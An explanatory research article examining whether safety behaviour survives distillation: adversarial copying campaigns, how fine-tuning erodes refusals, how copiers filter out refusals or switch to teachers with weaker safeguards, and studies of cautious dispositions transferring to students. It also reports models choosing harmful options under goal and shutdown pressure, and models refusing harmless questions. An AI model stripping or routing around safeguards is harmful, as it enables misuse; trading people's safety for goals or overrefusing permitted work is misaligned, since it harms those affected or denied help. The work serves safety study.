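# Can safety behaviour be made inseparable from capability in a model's outputs?

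## What would it mean for safety to be inseparable from capability?

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate text written by another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own systems, mostly to get a small model that does much of what a large one does but costs far less to run. The method also works on somebody else's system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, therefore distinguishes authorised distillation, which happens inside a company or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, in which an outsider collects a model's outputs, often in breach of its terms of use, and trains a new model on them.

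Developers worry that adversarial distillation may lose them business and also produce copies that have their models' skills but not the safeguards. A company works hard to get its model to decline harmful requests and act carefully, but an outsider who trains a student model on its answers doesn't have to repeat that work. One conceivable remedy is to shape the original model's outputs so that a student can't learn the skill from them without also learning the safe behaviour. Whether anyone can do that depends heavily on how strictly one reads "can't".

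### How a student learns from a teacher

An imitator starts with a large set of prompts, typically mathematics, science or programming questions with known answers. It sends these to the teacher and stores the final answers and, where possible, the reasoning traces, which are the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers. Companies that sell reasoning models usually hide the full trace. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders get around this by asking for worked reasoning in the prompt, or by having the teacher critique or grade a piece of reasoning and keeping its explanation.

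The imitator then selects which of the teacher's samples to train on. The usual rule, described in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), is to keep a sample only when its final answer matches the known one. In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) write this step as an operator $\Phi$, which takes a question and the teacher's samples and returns the training data. $\Phi$ can filter the samples or rewrite them. Either way, the imitator chooses $\Phi$, and the teacher's owner has no control over that choice.

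The student then trains on the surviving text. At each point it takes in the question and the teacher's answer so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

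$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ \log\frac{1}{p_\theta\big(y_{i,t}\mid q_i,\ y_{i,<t}\big)}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples that came out of selection, $q_i$ the question in sample $i$, $y_{i,t}$ token number $t$ of the teacher's text for it, $y_{i,<t}$ everything before that token, $T_i$ the length of that text, $\theta$ the student's weights and $p_\theta$ the probability that the student gives with those weights. Suppose the student gives three successive tokens of the teacher's answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.01. They add 0.69, 0.11 and 4.61 to the loss. Nearly all the pressure falls on the third token, where the teacher wrote something that the student almost never would have.

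The formula has no separate term for safety, so it gives a token from a derivation the same weight as a token from a remark about handling a chemical carefully. Training therefore moves the student toward every habit that affects the teacher's choice of words, including habits the imitator didn't want. A habit that doesn't affect those words can't be transferred this way.

Someone who owns the teacher can use a richer signal than its text, by reading its probabilities for all possible next tokens and training the student to match the whole distribution. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the loss at a single position $c$ as $-\sum_a q(a\mid c)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c)$, where $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $\pi_\theta$ the student's. Outsiders can seldom do this because, as Luo and colleagues point out, it requires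 access to the teacher's internal scores and a token vocabulary that both models share. But they can approximate it by training on the teacher's text. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives such training as a sampled version of the same objective. If the teacher would pick the cautious word three times in ten, about three in ten of the stored samples will have it, and a student that fits those samples learns the same preference. With enough text, the student can learn even a slight preference.

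In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained open models from the Qwen and Llama families to reproduce 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model R1, with no further training stage. On AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, the student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% at the first attempt, against 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without imitation, solved 47.0%. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites findings that as few as 1,000 good traces drastically raise a student's mathematics scores. Any safety behaviour that a student learns from such text may therefore have to be learned from very little of it.

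### The other training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, as above. Imitators often go on to reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The two stages help each other. According to *NaturalThoughts*, SFT on a teacher's traces can give a student new ways of reasoning, which RL then explores.

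DeepSeek's version of RL has the model attempt each question 16 times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the right attempts each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

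How RL affects a model's conduct depends on what the scoring covers. DeepSeek scored an early model, R1-Zero, only on correctness and format. For R1 it added other scores, including a safety score from a separate model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Someone outside DeepSeek who distils R1 and then runs RL on mathematics problems has no safety scorer unless they build one.

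Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the notation of *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has the implicit reward

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which measures how much more probable the answer has become relative to a fixed reference model, with $\beta$ as a scaling constant. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ the worse one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains on the worse one.

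Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that supervised fine-tuning works token by token toward one specific text, whereas training on preferences works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Someone who copies a model by collecting its answers gets only what the model did write, so if the owner trained in some piece of caution by marking bad answers as bad, the copier never sees those bad answers.

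In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher only scores it, word by word. Song and Zheng explain that this is useful because a student that has just made a mistake needs guidance in a situation the teacher's stored answers don't cover. The usual form of the method requires live access to the teacher's probabilities, so it's mainly a tool for the teacher model's owners.

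Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Each layer of a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers take as input. In steering, researchers find a direction in these activations that goes with some behaviour, such as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding a multiple of this direction while the model runs makes the behaviour stronger or weaker.

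### Refusals and dispositions

If a user asks a model for a working nerve-agent recipe and the model declines, that is a refusal. Benchmarks such as HarmBench measure refusals by sending a model harmful requests and counting how often it complies.

A disposition is a general tendency in how a model acts, and it can matter even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, give the example of an AI that runs a delivery fleet. It can keep its current routes at safe speeds or switch to a routing system that halves delivery times but carries a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both options do the job, so there is nothing to refuse. One of their models went through the pros and cons and chose the faster routing, citing efficiency and industry practice. Another went through much the same pros and cons and kept the safe routes.

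The scenario belongs to a set of 2,440 that Simhi, Herzig and colleagues built for *ManagerBench* (2025). They report two main numbers. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios with a risk to people in which the model takes the safe option. Control pragmatism is the share of parallel scenarios, with only cheap and replaceable objects at risk, in which the model pursues its goal. The control scenarios are meant to detect overly cautious models. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, avoided harm to people 96% of the time but pursued its goal in only 13% of the control scenarios, where the worst outcome was something like damaged furniture. Simhi and colleagues also found that models, when asked directly, rate harms much as people do. Models that choose the harmful option recognize the harm but give it too little weight against the goal.

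A model's refusals and dispositions can change separately. Tang and Yen used 22 short scenarios to train a version of the open model Qwen3-32B toward accepting harm. Its harm avoidance fell from 51% to 25%, but its compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench only went from 4.5% to 5.5%. That change isn't statistically significant, so the model would have passed a safety check that only counted refusals.

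A cautious disposition may also be harder to keep out of harvested data than refusals are. Each refusal is a separate record, made up of a harmful prompt and the model's refusal to answer it. An imitator who sends only physics problems will rarely collect one, and an imitator who does collect some can delete them with a simple search. A cautious disposition, if it shows at all in answers to physics problems, is part of the text that the imitator wants to keep.

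### Three strengths of "inseparable"

In the weakest useful sense of "inseparable", *inheritance by default*, the student model picks up the safety trait unless someone acts to prevent it. One can test this by training a student in the ordinary way and measuring whether it has the trait.

*Costly removal* is a stronger condition. Someone can remove the trait from the student, but only with much effort or a notable loss of skill. Testing this means having people try hard to remove the trait and recording how much effort they spent and how much skill the student lost. The result holds only until someone finds an easier or less damaging method.

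The strongest claim, *dependent capability*, is that nobody can have the skill without the safety trait. It covers every student that anyone could build, so no number of experiments can establish it, and one counterexample refutes it. For some skills a near-counterexample already exists. R1-Zero, whose training scored only correctness and format, solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, about two points below R1, whose training also scored safety. Competition mathematics evidently doesn't need safety training. For that skill, a developer could hope at most for the narrower claim that a student can't learn it *from these particular outputs* without acquiring the trait.

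Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, put the problem and the hoped-for remedy into symbols. Let $\mathcal{K}(M)$ be the useful capabilities of a model $M$, let $\mathcal{G}(M)$ be the properties that matter for keeping it under control, such as consistent refusals, and let $\Delta$ measure the distance between two models on either one. For a teacher $T$ and a student $S$, the usual asymmetry is that

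$$\Delta(\mathcal{K}(S),\mathcal{K}(T))\ \text{is small, while}\ \Delta(\mathcal{G}(S),\mathcal{G}(T))\ \text{is not.}$$

Sometimes distillation even makes the student less safe. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distillation on harmless instruction data made all three students easier to attack on most safety benchmarks. The success rate of harmful requests against the Gemma student rose by about 35 points on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should decline.

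The remedy is a coupling condition:

$$\Delta(\mathcal{K}(S),\mathcal{K}(T))\le\varepsilon\ \Longrightarrow\ \Delta(\mathcal{R}(S),\mathcal{R}(T))\le g(\varepsilon),\qquad g(\varepsilon)\to 0\ \text{as}\ \varepsilon\to 0$$

If the student is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the teacher in capability, it must also be within $g(\varepsilon)$ of the teacher in the safety profile $\mathcal{R}$, where $g(\varepsilon)$ shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does. A student that is far from the teacher in safety must therefore be less capable than the teacher.

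Wei and Shu use $\mathcal{R}$ for internal stability, roughly how far good performance depends on the model's internal steps staying within set bounds, and they sketch an architecture meant to produce the coupling. This is different from the $\mathcal{G}$ of the asymmetry. A model could be perfectly stable in this sense and still answer every harmful request. To apply the condition to copied safeguards, one has to replace $\mathcal{R}$ with a refusal or harm-avoidance score. The condition still makes sense after that swap, but it needs its own evidence, and the paper is purely theoretical.

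In an invented example that applies the condition to refusals, the teacher scores 80 on a skill test and refuses 95% of harmful requests. If $g(\varepsilon)=4\varepsilon$, each point of skill lost allows a difference of at most four percentage points in the refusal rate.

| Model | Skill | Refusal | Skill gap | Refusal gap | Largest refusal gap allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80 | 95 | – | – | – | – |
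| Student A | 78 | 30 | 2 | 65 | 8 | broken |
| Student B | 78 | 90 | 2 | 5 | 8 | met |
| Student C | 60 | 30 | 20 | 65 | 80 | met |

Student A shows the usual asymmetry. If ordinary training on the teacher's text produces Student B, the student inherits the trait by default, but a determined person may still be able to turn B into A. If everyone who tries this ends up with C, or has to spend a great deal of money to reach A, the trait is hard to remove. Safety is inseparable from capability only if nobody can build A by any method.

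The function $g$ determines how much skill a model must lose when its refusals are reduced. Under $g(\varepsilon)=4\varepsilon$, bringing refusals down to 30 means losing at least 65/4, or about 16 points of skill. Under $g(\varepsilon)=30\varepsilon$, the minimum loss would be a little over two points, and the condition would be true but nearly worthless. Even under $g(\varepsilon)=4\varepsilon$, Student C meets the condition while complying with most harmful requests. If a skill of 60 is enough to help with a cyberattack, the coupling has protected nobody. The condition also depends only on skill, so a removal that takes a year of computing but loses no skill would break it, although most people would call that removal costly.

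Wei and Shu state the condition for a teacher and student from the same model family, but an outsider who has collected the teacher's text can train any model on it. Whether a student counts as "close" to its teacher also depends on the test. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) collects cases where a student keeps the main score but drifts from its teacher in ways the score doesn't measure. Refusals and dispositions can change separately, so meeting the condition for one is no evidence of meeting it for the other, and each has to be checked.

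### Who is doing the copying

How tightly safety must be bound to capability depends on the imitator. The easiest kind to handle trains a student on everything the teacher returns, including refusals, and does nothing more. A company shrinking its own model may work like this, and so may a hobbyist with a ready-made data set. Inheritance by default is enough for them, because $\Phi$ removes neither refusals nor dispositions, so both can pass to the student.

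A second kind of imitator is indifferent to safety and keeps only useful data. Someone who wants a good coding model discards refusals along with wrong answers because neither helps with coding. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes extraction campaigns focused on reasoning, tool use and coding, which look more like this than like sabotage. Inheritance by default is still the right goal, but the trait has to be part of the useful answers, which rules out stand-alone refusals and makes dispositions the better candidate. The trait also has to survive later RL. If the cautious student finishes fewer tasks, it scores lower, and RL will gradually remove the caution without anyone deciding to. So this imitator also calls for a modest amount of costly removal. Losing the trait should reduce the model's skill at least a little, so that an indifferent developer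 has no reason to lose it.

The hardest imitators to stop are those who want to remove the safety behaviour. They filter the data, train the student to comply with harmful requests, test it and repeat. Inheritance by default hardly slows them down. Costly removal works better the smaller their budget is, so it might deter a hobbyist but probably not a state. Only dependent capability would work against someone patient and well funded, and even that can be bypassed. Anthropic notes that imitators also use a model's outputs to produce tasks for reinforcement learning. A student that learns from its own attempts at those tasks never trains on the teacher's answers, so it can't learn anything the owner put into them.

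## What happens to safeguards when a model is copied today?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of copying its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: more than 13 million by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek. It warned that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that keep people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks.

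In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported higher numbers than before, attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It also stated, without the earlier hedge, that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorised lab distils it. If this is right, ordinary copying fails even the weakest test, which is whether a copy inherits safeguards by default.

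### What the accusers have shown

Anthropic has detailed evidence of copying. It traced accounts to companies through IP addresses and request metadata, and it watched MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. It has published nothing comparable on safeguards, and neither document gives a refusal rate for any copy. The closest evidence is its own distillation research, which it mentions without giving figures. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. This makes missing safeguards more worrying, but the finding is about capability and doesn't show whether copies lack safeguards.

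The US government's statements are mostly about copying too. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and describes billions of tokens taken since at least late 2024. The skills it lists for DeepSeek include legal work, agentic tasks and creative writing. Its executive summary warns of cheaper and faster Chinese development and a threat to American technological leadership, but doesn't mention unsafe copies.

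A White House memo had made a similar accusation in April. The White House also warned that distillation could weaken safety features, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the copies' abilities might not hold up over time. According to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*, the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", which denies the copying but doesn't address whether a copy would be safe.

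Testing the accused companies' products wouldn't show what copying does to safeguards either. NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on American models' outputs. On a Chinese-language test in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions and gave no harmful replies. But DeepSeek also did its own safety training on R1, so we can't tell from this result how much of R1's caution, if any, came from Claude or GPT. Isolating the effect of copying requires student models with a known teacher and a known starting point.

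### Four ways to end up without refusals

A copy can lack its teacher's refusals because its training data contains none, as when an imitator asks the teacher only for code and mathematics. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses similar data, 10,000 examples without harmful content from a public collection of DeepSeek reasoning. A keyword search flagged 146 of them, nearly all because the word "ricin" appeared in a chemistry or science question.

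Alternatively, the imitator may have collected refusals and deleted them. The student trains on the same text whether refusals were deleted or never present, so no test of the student can show which happened without knowledge of what the imitator did.

Separately, fine-tuning can erode safeguards that a student model already has. Even unrelated, harmless material can make the model stop refusing harmful requests, whether a teacher model or a person wrote it.

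Lastly, the student may never have had any safety training. Developers of open models usually publish a base model, which has mainly learned to predict text, and an instruct version, which has also been trained to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. If an imitator starts from the base model, the student rarely refuses harmful requests to begin with.

These explanations call for different remedies. If refusals are absent from the training data, the teacher's owner might pass safety behaviour to the student by including it in the teacher's ordinary answers. If fine-tuning erodes refusals whatever the text, any safety behaviour the student inherits also has to survive further fine-tuning.

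### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The student models that DeepSeek trained from R1 are the best-documented copies of a reasoning model. They are authorised copies, but DeepSeek made them much as an outsider would, using only supervised fine-tuning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports "a systematic degradation of safety alignment" in such students, whether or not they reason before answering.

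Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. The same paper tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, under an attack meant to make it comply with harmful requests. On AdvBench, a standard set of such requests, the attack never succeeded with reasoning switched on, but it succeeded 35.2% of the time with reasoning reduced.

The most detailed comparison comes from Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*. They compared reasoning models with instruct models of similar size from the Qwen and Llama families. One group consisted of four R1 students with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Another consisted of s1.1 models, which had learned to reason by SFT on a small set of traces, and a third of models trained with RL. On harmful requests, the safety score fell from 80% for the instruct models to 20% for the R1 students. The other results are much less uniform:

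| Average over each group, neutral instructions | Instruct | SFT on traces | RL | R1 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score when continuing offensive text | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers (%) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct verdicts on short moral questions (%) | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals of those same harmless questions (%) | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |

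The R1 students were hardly more toxic than the instruct models, but they gave stereotyped answers twice as often. They did better on privacy. Kini and colleagues put several people's personal details into the conversation and then asked for one person's. After three examples in which the assistant declined such a request, the instruct models leaked the details 22.4% of the time and the R1 students 5.1%. After three examples in which the assistant complied, the instruct models leaked them 96.5% of the time and the R1 students 49.7%.

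The R1 students answered harmful requests more often, but they also refused harmless moral questions more often and leaked less private information. If distillation simply removed a general tendency to refuse, all three measures should have moved toward compliance.

I would not put much weight on the exact refusal rates, though.

 For the SFT group, correct verdicts and refusals add up to 108%, which means the scoring counted some replies as both.

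A larger problem with the comparison is that DeepSeek trained all four of these R1 students from base models, not from the instruct models. The students never had the instruct models' safety training, so their 20% safety score isn't evidence that distillation destroyed safeguards. It does show that 800,000 samples of R1's text were not enough to teach them the refusals they lacked.

The s1.1 models started from instruct versions and were trained on roughly 1,000 traces that R1 wrote. The group labelled SFT is therefore also made up of R1 copies, but with a safer starting point and far less training text. It did much worse on toxicity and moral verdicts than the group trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. The size and breadth of DeepSeek's data may explain the gap, since about a quarter of those samples were ordinary tasks such as writing and translation, but the two groups differ in too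 many ways to be sure.

Kini and colleagues suggest that the damage follows from how far a model drifts from its instruct baseline. They measure drift as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $P$ is the reasoning model, $Q$ the instruct model, $x$ a prompt and $y$ an answer that $P$ writes. The value is large when the reasoning model writes things that the instruct model would almost never write. On recent news questions it was 294 for the smallest s1.1 model and 12 for the smallest R1 student, which fits the idea. On the toxicity prompts it fits less well: the R1 student drifted slightly further than the RL model (357 against 346), while R1 students as a group were much less toxic.

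Longer outputs also inflate the measure. A difference that averages 0.1 per token adds up to 5 over a 50-token answer and 300 over a 3,000-token reasoning trace, so a model can score high on drift mostly because it has learned to produce longer reasoning.

In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, R1's own refusal rate was about ten points below that of the best model tested, and it refused only 32% of discriminatory questions, so even a perfect copy would have refused no more often. The students' starting points also mattered. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), the 32-billion-weight Qwen student was generally the best at refusing, and the 1.5-billion-weight one did worst on harmlessness, although both had learned from R1.

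None of these tests measures a cautious disposition. The moral questions come closest, but they ask only for a verdict, not for a choice.

### Students that already had safeguards

Safety erosion is easier to study in student models that start out safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* compares two ways of training each of three small instruct models on the same harmless instruction data. One is distillation from a larger model of the same family, and the other is plain SFT on the reference answers, without a teacher.

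Distillation raised the success rate of harmful requests against the Gemma student on SORRY-Bench from 16.0% to 51.4%, and plain SFT raised it to 53.2%. For Qwen on HarmBench, distillation raised the rate from 17.7% to 30.8%, and plain SFT raised it to 31.9%. The teacher made almost no difference in these two cases, so most of the loss of safety must come from the fine-tuning itself. For Llama, however, the HarmBench rate rose from 12.2% to 22.5% with plain SFT and to 39.8% with distillation, so the teacher's signal did add to the loss.

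Those figures are for training in the chat format, in which special markers show who is speaking. When the researchers left the markers out of training, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose only to 19.2%, and Qwen's HarmBench rate hardly moved. Gemma kept its refusals but gained little of the skill it was supposed to learn. Its score for following instructions rose from 22.4 to only 23.6, compared with 30.2 when the markers were included.

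The Gemma student's rate was 18.3% when only the student saw the chat format, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. The researchers attribute most of the damage to the format on the student's side, but these results suggest that the combination matters more. Whether a safeguard survives can evidently depend on a technical choice unrelated to the content of the data.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied a model more as an outsider would. They sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on a random 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. On 50 harmful medical prompts, an automatic classifier labelled 86% of the fine-tuned model's replies unsafe, compared with 66% for Meditron-7B and 46% for the Llama model before fine-tuning.

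Their evidence that the copy gained the teacher's skill but not its safety is weak on both points. On a larger set of 5,000 harmful prompts, the rates were 65.3% for the student, 48.9% for its teacher, Meditron, and 47.7% for the Llama model before training. Meditron was no safer than the model the student started from, so there was little safety to inherit. Whether the student copied the skill is also doubtful, because on one of their two measures of similarity in meaning, the Llama model's answers were closer to Meditron's before training than after.

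The small test also has a scoring problem. Jahan and Sun counted Meditron as declining to give a substantive answer to 86% of the 50 prompts, but the classifier marked 66% of its replies unsafe, so at least half of its replies must have been counted as both declining and unsafe.

The comparison between the student and its starting point still holds. Training on harmless medical answers made the student about 18 points more likely to give an unsafe reply on the large test. Because it became less safe than it had been, a lack of earlier safety training can't be the whole explanation. Deletion isn't the explanation either, because the answers were drawn at random. But the experiment can't separate erosion from the absence of refusals in the data. For that, Jahan and Sun would have needed a second student trained on the same answers with some refusals mixed in.

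### A teacher's censorship

DeepSeek's models also decline or deflect questions that are politically sensitive in China. Although this isn't a safety behaviour, it resembles one in that the model holds back on certain topics and is otherwise helpful. In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT reported that a student model distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash hadn't learned this behaviour.

In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, describes how the company used DeepSeek to train OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on finance problems. His team then wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese topic with a comparable one elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. Four other AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with a sample of human ratings. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's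 scores for the two topics differed by 45 points. Each trained model's difference was within one point of that of the GPT-OSS model it came from.

The training data contained nothing politically sensitive, so there was nothing in it for DeepSeek to censor. The teacher and student also came from different model families, which cgorlla gives as a reason to expect no hidden transfer. The result is good evidence that a topic-specific restraint doesn't transfer between unrelated models through narrow data unrelated to that topic. We can't infer much from it about training on data that includes the restraint.

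The GPT-OSS student in CTGT's experiment never had DeepSeek's censorship, and it kept its own way of answering political questions. The experiment therefore doesn't support the broader lesson that Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* draws from it, that if censorship is so easy to strip away, other guardrails must be too. Semafor also notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't check how the student handled prompts that trigger general safety rules.

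### What copiers choose to keep

That leaves deliberate filtering. The only direct evidence for it comes from the campaigns. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, used Claude to score and filter its training data and to clean up harvested reasoning, but does not report that Zhipu was removing refusals.

Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable, whose cyber safeguards are stricter than those of earlier Claude models. The safeguards thwarted the attempt, so Zhipu's researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Fable's refusals protected its skills from being copied but didn't make Zhipu's model more cautious, because a developer that runs into refusals can copy a model that refuses less.

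Developers who copy a model can also collect examples of restraint from its outputs, and they can choose which kind. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to steer away from those topics.

The experiments show most firmly that training can erode a model's existing refusals, because the students trained without any teacher lost refusals as well. The R1 students show that a copy built on a base model can remain far less safe than an instruct model. It is still unknown whether including refusals in the training data would have prevented either outcome. A clean test would train separate copies of the same instruct model on a teacher's answers with refusals, the teacher's answers without refusals, and human-written answers, then repeat all three runs from the base model.

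## Do students pick up a teacher's caution from ordinary answers?

Copying experiments usually compare teachers that differ in dozens of ways, so it is hard to say which difference changed the student. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen made several versions of one teacher that differ almost only in how readily they accept harm to people. They trained students on these teachers' correct answers to science questions, and in most pairings the students of the cautious teacher became more cautious than those of the careless one. The students' refusals did not show this pattern.

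### One model with opposite dispositions

Tang and Yen started from the open model Qwen3-32B and 22 unfinished sentences about decisions, each with a cautious and a careless ending. For example, after "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I", the speaker in the cautious ending holds the change back until the risk is gone, while the speaker in the careless one treats two percent as low enough to go ahead. They used latent adversarial training to train one copy of the model toward the cautious endings (the harm-avoiding teacher) and another toward the careless ones (the harm-accepting teacher). At each step, an optimiser searches for a small change to the model's activations that would push it toward the opposite ending, and the model is trained to write the intended one despite that change.

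As a control, another copy trained on 22 sentences of the same form about neutral matters, such as whether to give distances in metres or feet. This control matters because most of the effect in an early pilot came from the format of the training statements. The pilot's teacher learned to agree or disagree with short statements about personality, and its acceptance of harm rose by 26 points, but a copy trained on unrelated statements in the same agree-or-disagree format showed 68% of that rise. In the final design, the neutral copy stayed within about two points of the original model.

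Training toward the careless endings cut harm avoidance on ManagerBench from 51% to 25%, but training toward the cautious ones raised it only to 56%. All three versions scored about 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

The teachers worked through 16,364 science questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version of the teacher got it right at least once, which left 6,943. For each remaining question, they took one correct answer from the original model, one from the harm-avoiding teacher and one from the harm-accepting teacher. This gave them three data sets that cover the same questions and include no harmful requests or refusals. An imitator who wanted only correct science answers would collect similar data.

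Tang and Yen then fine-tuned three small students on each data set: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Qwen2.5 is an older model from the same family as the teacher, so Granite and Ministral are the better tests of copying between different companies' models. They then repeated the procedure with a second teacher, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

### What the students learned

The main test was ManagerBench, which measures harm avoidance (taking the safe option when people are at risk) and control pragmatism (pursuing the goal when only cheap objects are at risk). To add pressure, Simhi and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the harm is improbable and hard to trace, competitors already accept it, and the model may face shutdown if it misses its targets.

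Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. Granite avoided harm in 51.5% and 28.1%, respectively. The transfer ratio in the last column below is the gap between each model's two students divided by the gap between their teachers.

| Harm avoidance (%) | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Transfer ratio |
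|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-32B teachers themselves* | – | 50.6 | 24.9 | 56.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 0.88 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 0.48 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 0.75 |
| *Mistral-Small teachers themselves* | – | 36.8 | 21.2 | 48.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 0.51 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 0.22 |
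| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.01 |

With the Qwen3 teachers, the order is the same in every student. Qwen2.5 also learned the intended skill, going from 37% to between 55% and 58% on science questions it hadn't trained on. Granite had less room to improve and went from 60% to at most 64%, so it took on the teacher's disposition while gaining very little skill.

The headline numbers somewhat overstate the transfer, because they come from the first run, which happened to give the largest gap for both students. When Tang and Yen retrained Qwen2.5 and Granite with two other random seeds, the gaps were 19 and 23 points for Qwen2.5 (against 28 in the first run) and 19 and 17 points for Granite (against 23). Averaged over the three runs, the transfer ratios drop to about 0.74 for Qwen2.5 and 0.62 for Granite, which are still high for answers that never mention safety.

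Ministral and Granite ended up slightly more cautious than they began after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, so it would also be wrong to say that this teacher made its students careless. They look careless only next to the students of the original Qwen3-32B, which raised harm avoidance in all three students by 10 to 21 points. Granite's rise was three times the extra caution it got from the deliberately cautious teacher.

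The choice of teacher clearly affects the student's caution, but nobody could have predicted the student's level from the teacher's. Qwen3-32B was more cautious than any of the students, so its results alone would fit students simply drifting toward their teacher. But the original Mistral teacher was also more cautious than all three students, though only slightly more than Qwen2.5, and two of the students became less cautious after copying it.

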